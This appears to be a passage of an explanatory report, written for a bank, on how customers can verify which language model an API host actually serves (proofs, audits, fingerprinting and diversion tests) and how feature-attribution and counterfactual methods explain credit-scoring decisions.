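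### Proving the calculation without revealing the weights

The reruns described so far require the weights, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep secret for their main models. A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check an answer without them. The host first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then proves that weights matching the commitment produce this output from this input. The verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

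The proof requires the host to express the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers. This is straightforward for additions and multiplications, but language models also use functions such as exponentials. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) replaces these with tables of 65,536 precomputed values. In tests on three small models, the substitution barely changed how well they predicted text.

NanoZK proves each layer's computation separately. The host commits to the activations passed between layers, and each proof shows that a layer correctly turned its committed inputs into its committed outputs. Proofs for neighbouring layers must refer to the same commitment, so the host can't swap in different activations between them. Several computers can work on the proofs at the same time.

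The models are tiny. The largest one Wang targeted was the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, 12 layers and a width of 768 activations per token. The table shows which times Wang measured and which are projections, and all of them exclude the initial setup.

| Part of the model | Width | Time to make the proof | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in one layer | 256 | 184 seconds | Measured on a processor |
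| One whole layer | 128 | 94 seconds | Measured on a processor |
| One whole layer | 768 | 68 seconds | Projected for a GPU |
| All 12 layers | 768 | 14 minutes | Projected for a GPU |
| All 12 layers | 768 | 2 minutes | Projected for 12 GPUs |

Other systems are faster. Wang lists reported times of 15.8 and 21.8 seconds for two of them at the size of GPT-2, though on different hardware. NanoZK has the advantage of small proofs, about 83 kilobytes for 12 layers, which people can check separately. Wang projects that checking all of them for GPT-2 would take about 6 minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 parallel threads. Running GPT-2 again would be much quicker, so such a proof is useful only if the weights are secret.

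Proofs take impractically long for larger models. Ong and colleagues calculate that an earlier system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas one proof could in principle cover the whole answer in a single pass, as a rerun does. Such proofs would still be too slow for a live conversation. Wang intends NanoZK for important decisions that can wait a few minutes and for occasional audits.

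### Cheaper audits of a secret model

IMMACULATE checks a random sample of a secret model's answers, so the host has to prove only a few of them. The host first publishes a commitment to a full-precision version of its model. As it answers requests, it records the scores from which it picks each token and sends the customer a commitment to them. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, then reveals its identity and demands a proof.

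To produce the proof, the host recalculates the answer at full precision and measures how far the original probabilities are from the new ones. For each token in the answer, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the host gave two candidate tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the full-precision model gives 50% each, the distance is 0.1. The auditor sees only how often each distance occurs.

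Guo and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens when the host was honest, 1.7% when it used 8-bit precision, and 11% when it substituted a model with 8 billion weights.

A single answer may contain few such tokens. Guo and colleagues set a detection threshold intended to keep false alarms very rare. At that threshold, one audit detected 8-bit quantization only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, and a substituted model at least 42% of the time. They estimate a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000, but they extrapolated it from a few thousand honest answers, none of which triggered an alarm.

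If an audit has a 1% chance of detecting an altered answer and the host alters 10% of its answers, each audit has a 0.1% chance (*pd*) of catching the host, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection. Guo and colleagues would tolerate up to three flags per 3,000 audits to avoid accusing an honest host over a false alarm. This lowers the chance of catching a dishonest host in one day's 3,000 audits to about 35%, but the host would be very unlikely to escape detection for a month.

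Recording the scores slowed the host by 1% or less. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that the method can also detect a host that bills for more hidden reasoning tokens than the model produced, but they didn't test this separately. Their prototype does the recalculation inside an Intel enclave instead of using zero-knowledge proofs, so it relies on attestation for the audited answers, even though they present IMMACULATE as needing no trusted hardware. The prototype doesn't need special GPUs, but the recalculation takes 400 to 900 times as long as running the model on a GPU.

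### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the bank has to trust | Cost to the host | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chipmaker, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware | About 20% on an H100 | Bugs in approved software |
| Exact rerun | A verifier with the weights | Records of the batch size and set-up | Changes that don't affect the numbers |
| TOPLOC | A verifier with the weights | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | How the host chose the tokens |
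| Token-DiFR | A verifier with the weights | None beyond accepting a seed | Very small changes |
| NanoZK | The mathematics and the proof software | Minutes per proof for a tiny model | A misleading description of the committed model |
| IMMACULATE | The auditor and, in the prototype, Intel | Up to 1%, plus the audits | Cheating on very few answers |

If the assistant uses an open model, Token-DiFR is probably the easiest method for the bank to start with, because the bank can run the first tests at temperature zero without asking the host for anything. Attestation is the only one of these methods that also hides customers' messages from the host.

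Each method compares the running model with a reference, so the bank also needs a reason to trust the reference. The bank can use the developer's signed file for an open model, but it has only the company's commitment for a secret one. A company could commit to a small model, sell it under the name of a large one, and pass every audit, because it would be running the model it committed to.

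## What can a customer learn about the model behind an API?

A company can prove which model it runs while keeping the weights secret, but only if it agrees to supply the records. If it doesn't, the bank sees only what comes back through the API, the interface its software uses to send requests. This is usually text, a token count and a bill. Since the bank last tested the model, the company may have updated it, quantized it or replaced it with a cheaper one.

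Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it, because a host can put the expected reply in the system prompt. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoid such questions for this reason in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. The bank has to look for patterns in the model's answers to other questions instead.

### Counting answers

Suppose the bank asks the API for a random number between 1 and 10. The genuine model answers "7" 60% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 45% of the time. One answer gives the bank almost no evidence of which model it is using, so it asks 190 times in separate conversations.

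The genuine model averages 114 sevens, with a standard deviation of about 6.8. If the bank flags the host at 96 or fewer sevens, or at 132 or more, it wrongly flags a genuine model about 1% of the time. The substitute averages 85.5 sevens and gives 96 or fewer about 95% of the time. This detection rate, one minus the miss rate, is called the test's power.

For shares *p* and *q*, the number of queries needed at this significance and power is roughly

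[2.58√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 1.64√(*q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*p* − *q*)².

This assumes the bank already knows the 60% figure. If it has to estimate that figure from a trusted copy of the model, it needs about 390 answers each from the copy and the API.

### Comparing whole texts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole passages instead of single answers. Their method is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of samples could have come from the same source. The customer sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sources is then

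average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the host's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If answers match at 12 positions on average within each set but only 9 between the sets, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether 6 is unusually large, the customer can shuffle the answers to each prompt into two random groups, recompute the distance, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled distances almost never reach 6, the sources probably differ.

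Gao and colleagues tested this on quantized models and on models whose text carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. With 25 prompts, about 10 answers per prompt and a false-positive rate of 5%, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The rate was lower when they compared characters instead of tokens. Customers often have to compare characters because many hosts return only text.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 on 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one company's version of one model. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models and nine companies. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. At a 1% significance level, 11 of the 31 failed, when chance alone would produce fewer than one failure on average. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test,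 and the outputs of its version of the smallest Llama model were about as far from the original's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

An audit cost less than a dollar but couldn't show why an endpoint differed. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect outputs. One was Together AI, which Liang co-founded and which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no host saw the results before publication.

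*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results for the same test. On smaller models, the test's detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about what false alarms alone would produce. A host that passes may therefore still be running a quantized model.

### Resellers and gateways

Later audits covered companies that sell access to other developers' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't offer them, without documenting where requests go. It found 17 such services used in 187 research papers.

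They then tested eight models at each of three resellers with LLMmap, a program that sends a set of questions and names the model in its database whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), LLMmap named a different model from the one advertised. For example, the answers from two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints were most similar to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

On six endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. Model equality testing had a false-positive rate of 4.67% but missed 18.67% of substitutes. LLMmap's errors are therefore too rare to explain 11 mismatches. But a mismatch doesn't prove fraud. In four of the 11 cases, LLMmap identified a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which a host would have little reason to substitute.

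A match doesn't guarantee the usual quality either. LLMmap identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers and 83.82% through Google's own API. The resellers' scores were so similar that they may have a common cause, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't find one.

Gateways offer many developers' models through one account. Lin and colleagues tested ten unnamed gateways by asking 55 questions five times each. A classifier predicted which model had written each answer from features such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and formatting. It identified 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the rate ranged from 13% to 97%, with three below 50%.

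If diversion to another model were the only cause, a gateway at 48% would be diverting about half its requests. The share could be smaller if the gateway adds its own instructions to every request, because those instructions might change the features the classifier uses.

The bill is easier to check. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied. One charged 7.6% more and another 62.8% more.

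### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random choices, such as a number, colour or city, in four languages. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47.

Bruckner measures how much two models' answers differ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of answer *i* from the two models, and *m*ᵢ is their average, it is

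½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ).

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If we count only "7" and "not 7", the two models in the bank's example differ by about 0.016. The median in Bruckner's tests was 0.489 for different models and 0.075 for two samples from the same model, so most of these questions separate models far better than the bank's question does.

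An audit with eight questions, each asked 15 times (120 queries), wrongly flags 10.6% of honest endpoints and misses the same share of substitutes when the threshold is set to make the two error rates equal. With all 40 questions (600 queries), both rates fall to 7.3%. This costs at most a few cents for most models, but a bank that dropped every host that failed the audit would drop many honest ones.

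The customer also needs a trusted endpoint for comparison, such as the developer's own. The test is less accurate when the trusted and suspect endpoints are run by different hosts, because their software can differ. Of 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model, 10 differed more than some pairs of different models do. The method also doesn't cover models that always reason before answering, since their first word isn't a direct sample of what they would say.

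### When a host diverts only some requests

A dishonest host can save money by sending only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. In the bank's example, the share of sevens then falls from 60% to 58.5%. This difference is a tenth as large as before, and the formula divides by its square, so the bank needs about 19,000 queries instead of 190. With 190, it would flag this host less than 2% of the time, hardly more often than it would flag an honest one.

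The bank can do better if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the genuine model almost never gives. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are like this. If the host diverts every query, five queries have about a 97% chance of producing at least one such answer. If it diverts a tenth of them, the bank needs 59 queries for a 95% chance, so the number of queries grows about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. But the false-positive rate over those 59 queries stays within 1% only if the genuine model gives such an answer less than about once in 5,900 tries.

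*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method for telling models apart by the short random strings they produce on request, such as eight digits. The auditor first collects strings from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to distinguish them. The auditor then fixes the number of queries before sending any to the suspect host, to avoid continuing until a suspicious result turns up by chance.

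IRIS can also estimate how much traffic the host diverts. If *f* is the share of telltale answers from the host, *a* the share from the genuine model and *s* the share from the substitute, the diverted fraction is about

(*f* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*).

With *a* = 2%, *s* = 62% and *f* = 20%, the estimate is 30%.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated hosts by mixing real answers from 17 models. With 80 queries, IRIS had an 85% chance of detecting a host that diverted 30% of requests to another model, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. The detection rate excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, mostly closely related ones, because their strings were too similar. In this version of the test, the number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the share diverted, so detecting a host that diverts 10% of requests would take about 720 queries.

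### Using the model's weights

If the advertised model is open, the bank can run it and measure how surprising it finds each answer. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do this with answers to ordinary prompts. The surprisal *s*ₜ of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If *H*ₜ is the average surprisal the model expects at that position, and σₜ² is the variance, the score of an answer is

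*z* = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²).

Answers from the genuine model usually score near 0. But honest hosts choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, which can shift all the scores. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to 0 overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The auditor sets the limit on this count by running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

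In one test on Qwen3.8-27B, a host would fail if more than 5 of 200 answers stood out. A host that diverts a tenth of requests to a substitute would return about 20 answers from it, so six of those standing out would be enough to fail. In 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, API-TAIL detected 10% diversion at least 69% of the time. Model equality testing detected none of the diversion in this comparison once Mei and colleagues set its threshold to tolerate the same legitimate configurations.

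API-TAIL's false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints, which exclude hosts that use 4-bit weights or openly add their own system prompt. One host that adds its own prompt failed 79% of tests on short answers and 99% on longer ones. API-TAIL also had trouble detecting the previous version of the same Qwen model. When that version ran on the developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of requests were diverted to it.

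| Method | What the customer needs besides the host's text | Queries to the host | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers from a trusted copy | About 250 | Median of 77.4% for quantized or watermarked models | 5% |
| One-word fingerprints | Answers from a trusted copy | About 120 | 89.4% for full substitution | 10.6% |
| IRIS | Answers from a trusted copy and likely substitutes | 80 | 85% for 30% diversion, without the most similar pairs | 1.7% |
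| API-TAIL | The model's weights | 200 | At least 69% for 10% diversion in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% |

These rates come from different models and different kinds of cheating, so they can't be used to rank the methods. If the bank buys access to a closed model, it can't use API-TAIL, and the other three methods require a source the bank already trusts.

A host could also recognize test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner's answer is to vary the wording of everyday questions each time, although he hasn't yet tested whether this changes the fingerprint. API-TAIL is harder to recognize because it uses ordinary requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which a weaker model learned to imitate another model's fingerprint.

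### Faults and announced changes

Even a real difference may be accidental, as with Anthropic's three bugs in August and September 2025. Two were the misrouted requests and the faulty token selection described earlier. The third put odd characters or broken code into some answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's incident log. One bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected some Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 requests from 26 August to 5 September. To a customer, this could look like a host diverting a small share of its traffic. Anthropic blamed the bugs alone and said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but customers can't confirm that from the text they receive.

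Honest hosts can also differ from one server to the next. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports discussion of how hard it is to run Claude on three hardware platforms. In a live test of one open model, IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts. Its developers attribute this to differences in quantization and low-level software.

Hosts disclose some model changes. When a host announces that a fallback model answered a request, the bank can leave that answer out of its test. The bank can also avoid model names ending in "-latest", which may point to a new version at any time, and request a dated version where the host offers one.

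Gao and colleagues suggest detecting unannounced updates by comparing an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones. This works for closed models and needs no other trusted source. The comparison can reveal a change, but not whether the new version is better or the old one was genuine.

### Developers that test other hosts

Developers of open models also have a reason to check hosts, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, offers a free test for hosts of Kimi K2. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a host the same conversations and tool descriptions that Moonshot used on its own API. It then checks whether the model calls tools in the same cases as on Moonshot's API and whether each call has the required format. For the bank's assistant, a badly formatted call could make a transfer fail.

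vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an honest host can fail. Moonshot's own API made 1,286 tool calls in the test without a formatting error. When an engineer ran the published weights on vLLM with its default settings, tool calling was broken.

Moonshot has since widened the programme. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* adds tests of image inputs and long mathematics problems, which can expose quantization damage that short tests miss. The company also works with the developers of vLLM and similar programs to fix the causes, gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems, and plans to keep a public table of results.

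Such tables help the bank choose a host, but they only show how an endpoint behaved on the day of the test. The prompts are public, so a dishonest host could prepare for them. The bank could run a similar comparison with its own unpublished requests, including the transfers its customers ask for most often.

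## Which methods explain the output of scoring models, and are they accurate?

Even if the bank knows which credit-scoring model it is running, it may not know why the model gave an applicant a particular score. Many scoring models add up the results of hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the applicant's data, and nobody can follow that many tests. The bank can run a second program to explain the score. Some of these programs use feature attribution, which divides the score among the individual items in the applicant's data. Others look for a counterfactual explanation, which is a change to the data that would have altered the decision.

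### Dividing a score among its inputs

Suppose the model predicts the risk of default from only two facts, income and missed payments. The average prediction for all applicants is 0.20, and the prediction for one applicant is 0.30. The bank wants to know how much of the 0.10 difference comes from each fact.

The program first works out what the model would predict from each fact alone. For this applicant, the prediction is 0.15 from her income and 0.40 from her missed payments. The effect of each fact depends on which one the program adds first, so it tries both orders and averages the two results.

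| Order | Effect of income | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 | 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15 |
| Missed payments first | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.20 = +0.20 |
| Average | −0.075 | +0.175 |

These averages are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share the gains of a cooperative game among its players. They add up to exactly 0.10.

For a model with *M* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

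φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *v*(*S*) is the prediction from the features in the set *S* alone, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. The sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name SHAP to the use of Shapley values to explain predictions. They proved that, among explanations that assign each feature a contribution and add these up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the contributions and the average prediction must sum to the prediction being explained. Second, a missing feature must get a contribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, that feature's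 contribution must not fall.

The two effects in the example also interact. If they simply added up, the risk would be 0.20 − 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.35, but the model predicts 0.30. Missed payments may raise the predicted risk less for people with a good income. Shapley values split the −0.05 difference equally between the two facts. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes an extension that reports the interaction separately. In this example, it gives −0.05 for income, +0.20 for missed payments and −0.05 for their interaction.

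### Choosing the baseline

A Shapley value is one feature's share of the difference between a prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction over a dataset. Changing the baseline can reverse the value's sign. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that each contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a bank's linear model lowers an applicant's predicted risk by 0.002 for every extra 1,000 dollars of income, and an applicant earns 55,000 dollars. If the baseline is all applicants, who earn 50,000 on average, her income contributes −0.01. If the baseline is approved applicants, who earn 65,000 on average, it contributes +0.02.

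Both figures are correct, but the bank has to choose which comparison to use and state its choice. A refused applicant probably wants to know how she differs from the people who got loans.

The bank also has to decide what a prediction from "income alone" means. It could average the predictions for people with the same income as the applicant, or put her income into everyone's records and average the new predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two methods give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

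Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment, and a model predicts a risk of 0.40 for them and 0.10 for the rest. The data also include a debt-collection flag that always matches the missed payments, but the model doesn't use it. For an applicant with both, the prediction is 0.15 above average. The first method attributes 0.075 to missed payments and 0.075 to the unused flag. The second attributes the full 0.15 to missed payments, but it has to run the model on combinations that no real applicant has, such as a debt-collection flag without a missed payment.

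### Why tree models are fast to explain

A model with 30 features has about a billion possible sets of features, so for most models a program can only estimate Shapley values from a sample of those sets. For tree models, it can calculate the values exactly.

The output of such a model is the sum of its trees' outputs, so the program can explain each tree separately and add up the results. Within a tree, each applicant ends at one leaf, which holds a number, and only the features tested on the way there matter. When a feature is missing, the program follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each one. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) describes how to do this for all sets at once, by tracking what proportion of them reaches each leaf. The number of steps is roughly proportional to

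*TLD*²,

where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million, which a computer can do in well under a second.

An older shortcut used only the order in which the tree tests features. In the bank's example, it would give income a contribution of −0.05 if the tree tests income first and −0.10 if it tests missed payments first. Lundberg and colleagues showed that this method can lower a feature's contribution when someone changes the model to rely on that feature more.

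They also estimated how long general-purpose methods would have taken on their data. Explaining a model of kidney disease with 333 features, trained on records of 10,745 hospital visits, would have taken almost two days of processor time, and calculating the interactions between features would have taken more than three years. Their tree method is several orders of magnitude faster for models of moderate size, and other programs are faster still. GPUTreeShap runs the calculation on a GPU, FastTreeShap stores intermediate results for reuse, and *Linear TreeShap* (2022) presents an exact algorithm that runs in linear time.

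Neural networks have no such exact shortcut, so teams use approximations. Basu (2025), in *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, uses a method whose computation grows in proportion to the number of cases in the baseline. Using a sample of 120 cases instead of all 7,352 in the training data cuts the computation by a factor of about 60. The bank can reduce it further by explaining only refusals, and can run the explanations overnight if nobody needs them at once.

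### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

LIME, another widely used attribution method, creates many variants of the applicant's data by replacing some of the values. It gets the scoring model's prediction for each variant, then fits a linear formula to these predictions, counting variants more heavily the more they resemble the original. The weights in this formula are the explanation.

Lundberg and Lee found that the same procedure produces Shapley values if a variant that keeps *k* of the applicant's *M* features counts in proportion to

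(*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) *k*(*M* − *k*)],

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *M*. LIME's usual weighting is a rule of thumb and doesn't have this property. Its results also depend on which variants the program happens to generate. A company that explains credit models for financial institutions told Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, that LIME's explanations often went against human intuition.

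### The smallest change that would get the loan

Suppose the bank lends at a predicted risk of 0.25 or less, so it refuses the applicant with 0.30. A counterfactual explanation is the set of data *c* closest to her own data *x* that would have led to a different decision:

minimize *d*(*x*, *c*), subject to decision(*c*) ≠ decision(*x*).

If each extra 1,000 dollars of income lowered her risk by 0.01 and one fewer missed payment lowered it by 0.08, she would have got the loan with either 5,000 dollars more income or one fewer missed payment.

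The distance *d* determines which of these changes is closer, so it has to put dollars and missed payments on one scale. The bank might divide each change by the feature's standard deviation. If that is 20,000 dollars for income and 2 for missed payments, the 5,000-dollar change in income has a distance of 0.25 and the change of one missed payment has a distance of 0.5, so the program selects the income change. If the standard deviation of income is only 8,000 dollars, the income distance rises to 0.625 and the program selects the missed payment instead.

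The applicant's income had a Shapley value of −0.075, which means it already made her a better risk than average, but more income would still get her the loan. A bank that based its advice on the Shapley values would mention only her missed payments, which she can't undo.

A program can restrict the search to features that people can change, but some suggestions may still be unrealistic. To earn 5,000 dollars more, the applicant might have to change jobs, and a short time in the new job may lower her score. Bhatt and colleagues describe an organization that checks applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The organization uses its training data to guide the search towards realistic cases and lets experts set further limits. Its search can return several alternatives in one run but, like other searches that work on any model, can't guarantee the closest answer.

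Bhatt and colleagues also point out that attackers use the same kind of search to find small changes that fool a model. The bank should therefore check that a suggested change would make the applicant more likely to repay. It should not present the suggestion as a promise, because it may have retrained the model by the time they return.

### Who uses these methods

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organizations. Among the organizations that explained their models, feature attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. Engineers debugging a model were the main users, followed by experts such as loan officers. Risk analysts at financial institutions served by a credit company reviewed Shapley values before a launch to check that the model relied on the same facts as a person would, but applicants did not see the values.

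The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations internal. Explanations often conflicted with experts' judgement, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and some explanations risked revealing private data. An insurer had hoped to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and mostly picked out the same few unusual past customers for everyone.

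Later interviews suggest the gap has lasted. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Data scientists used SHAP and LIME for technical and legal audiences but had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 found it hard to explain models to non-technical people, and three said limited computing power or staff time got in the way. Four mentioned legal duties to explain decisions. Both studies recruited largely through existing contacts, so they can't show how common any of this is across the industry.

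### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

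Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between explanations in several ways, including the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. If two lists of five share three features, the agreement is 60%. They compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86% of their responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

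Some of these conflicts arise only because the methods measure different things. For an applicant with a below-average income, a method based on slopes gives income a minus sign, because earning more would lower her risk. SHAP gives it a plus sign, because her income makes her riskier than average. Both are right, but they will look contradictory to someone who doesn't know the difference.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the scoring model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This would make explanations less confusing for the bank, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Lundberg and colleagues instead compared methods on 21 measures of explanation quality. Their tree method did best overall, although they had designed the measures themselves.

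*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. Suppose the bank's data include total debt and monthly debt payments, which nearly always rise and fall together. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on total debt and the other mostly on the payments. A faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. The bank can avoid both faults only by leaving the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

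The preprint proposes a remedy called DASH, which uses an ensemble of models. A bank could also report the two features as a single reason, "debt". If the bank runs one fixed model, a faithful ranking is enough to explain any single decision. But after the bank retrains it, an applicant whose finances haven't changed might get a different main reason.

### What an attribution can't reveal

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these predictions can be no better than guessing for any method that is complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the contribution it would have on its own.

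If a model's only feature is income, completeness requires income's contribution to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two such models each predict a risk of 0.30 at an income of $50,000 and 0.20 on average. Income then contributes +0.10 in both. But at $55,000, the first model predicts 0.25 and the second 0.35, with differences at other incomes keeping the averages equal. An applicant earning $50,000 can't tell from the +0.10 whether earning more would lower her predicted risk.

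The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way near an applicant. If *f* is the false-positive rate and *m* the miss rate, each for the least favourable model, then

(1 − *m*) − *f* ≤ 0.

In other words, the test can't be relied on to detect the behaviour more often than it raises a false alarm.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases, since attributions might be more accurate for real models than in the worst case. For one family of simple curves, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether a feature should go up or down to raise the output. LIME and gradient-based methods could do better on simple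 tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

These results don't affect what SHAP calculates, which is how a prediction differs from a baseline. They also don't apply to linear models. The theorem's assumptions suit neural networks better than trees, but the income example works for trees too, because a tree can produce either pattern.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether more income would help, the bank can raise the applicant's income in steps and record each prediction. Testing 20 values for each of 30 features takes 600 predictions, which requires little compute for a scoring model, but testing features one at a time misses the effects of changing several together.

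Rerunning the model cannot show what causes people to default. Basu gives the example of a bank's marketing model whose predictions depended heavily on how staff contacted customers. The contact method may have mattered only because it was correlated with something else, such as the timing of the campaign.

### Models that people can read directly

The bank could avoid separate explanations by using a simpler model. One option is a generalized additive model:

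score = *b* + *g*₁(income) + *g*₂(missed payments) + …

Each function *g* can have any shape but depends on only one feature, so the bank can draw it as a curve and read off what an applicant's income adds to her score. The curves are the model itself, so they can't misrepresent it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining complex models after the fact when the stakes are high, because the explanations may not be faithful to the model. Such explanations may also be open to abuse. Krishna and colleagues cite research in which attacks on LIME and SHAP made a biased model look fair.

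The evidence that simple models are less accurate depends on how simple the model is. Five of the practitioners whom Habiba and colleagues interviewed described a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, which is the usual objection to simple models. On three medical datasets, Lundberg and colleagues found that boosted trees (trees trained one after another to correct earlier errors) were more accurate than linear models. But *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) compared boosted trees with an additive model on census data about income, and the additive model was slightly more accurate (90.7% against 90.4%). Linear models may therefore be less accurate because they fit only straight lines, rather than because they are readable. The census comparison used only one dataset, which was not about credit, so the bank should train both boosted trees and an additive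 model on its own records and compare them.

A purely additive risk model also omits interactions between features, such as the one between income and missed payments, unless its designers add terms for specific pairs.

A readable model can still misrepresent which features affect an outcome. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. When the relationship was curved, a linear model compensated for its poor fit by giving weight to irrelevant features. Correlated features are also a problem for readable models. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, the imbalance in weight between such features is most extreme in Lasso, a method for fitting linear models that may give all the weight to one of two similar features and none to the other.

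### How data scientists read the displays

Even an accurate explanation helps little if people misread it. Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model, its data and a display of either SHAP values or the curves of an additive model. They had altered the data to create typical faults, such as changing the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age.

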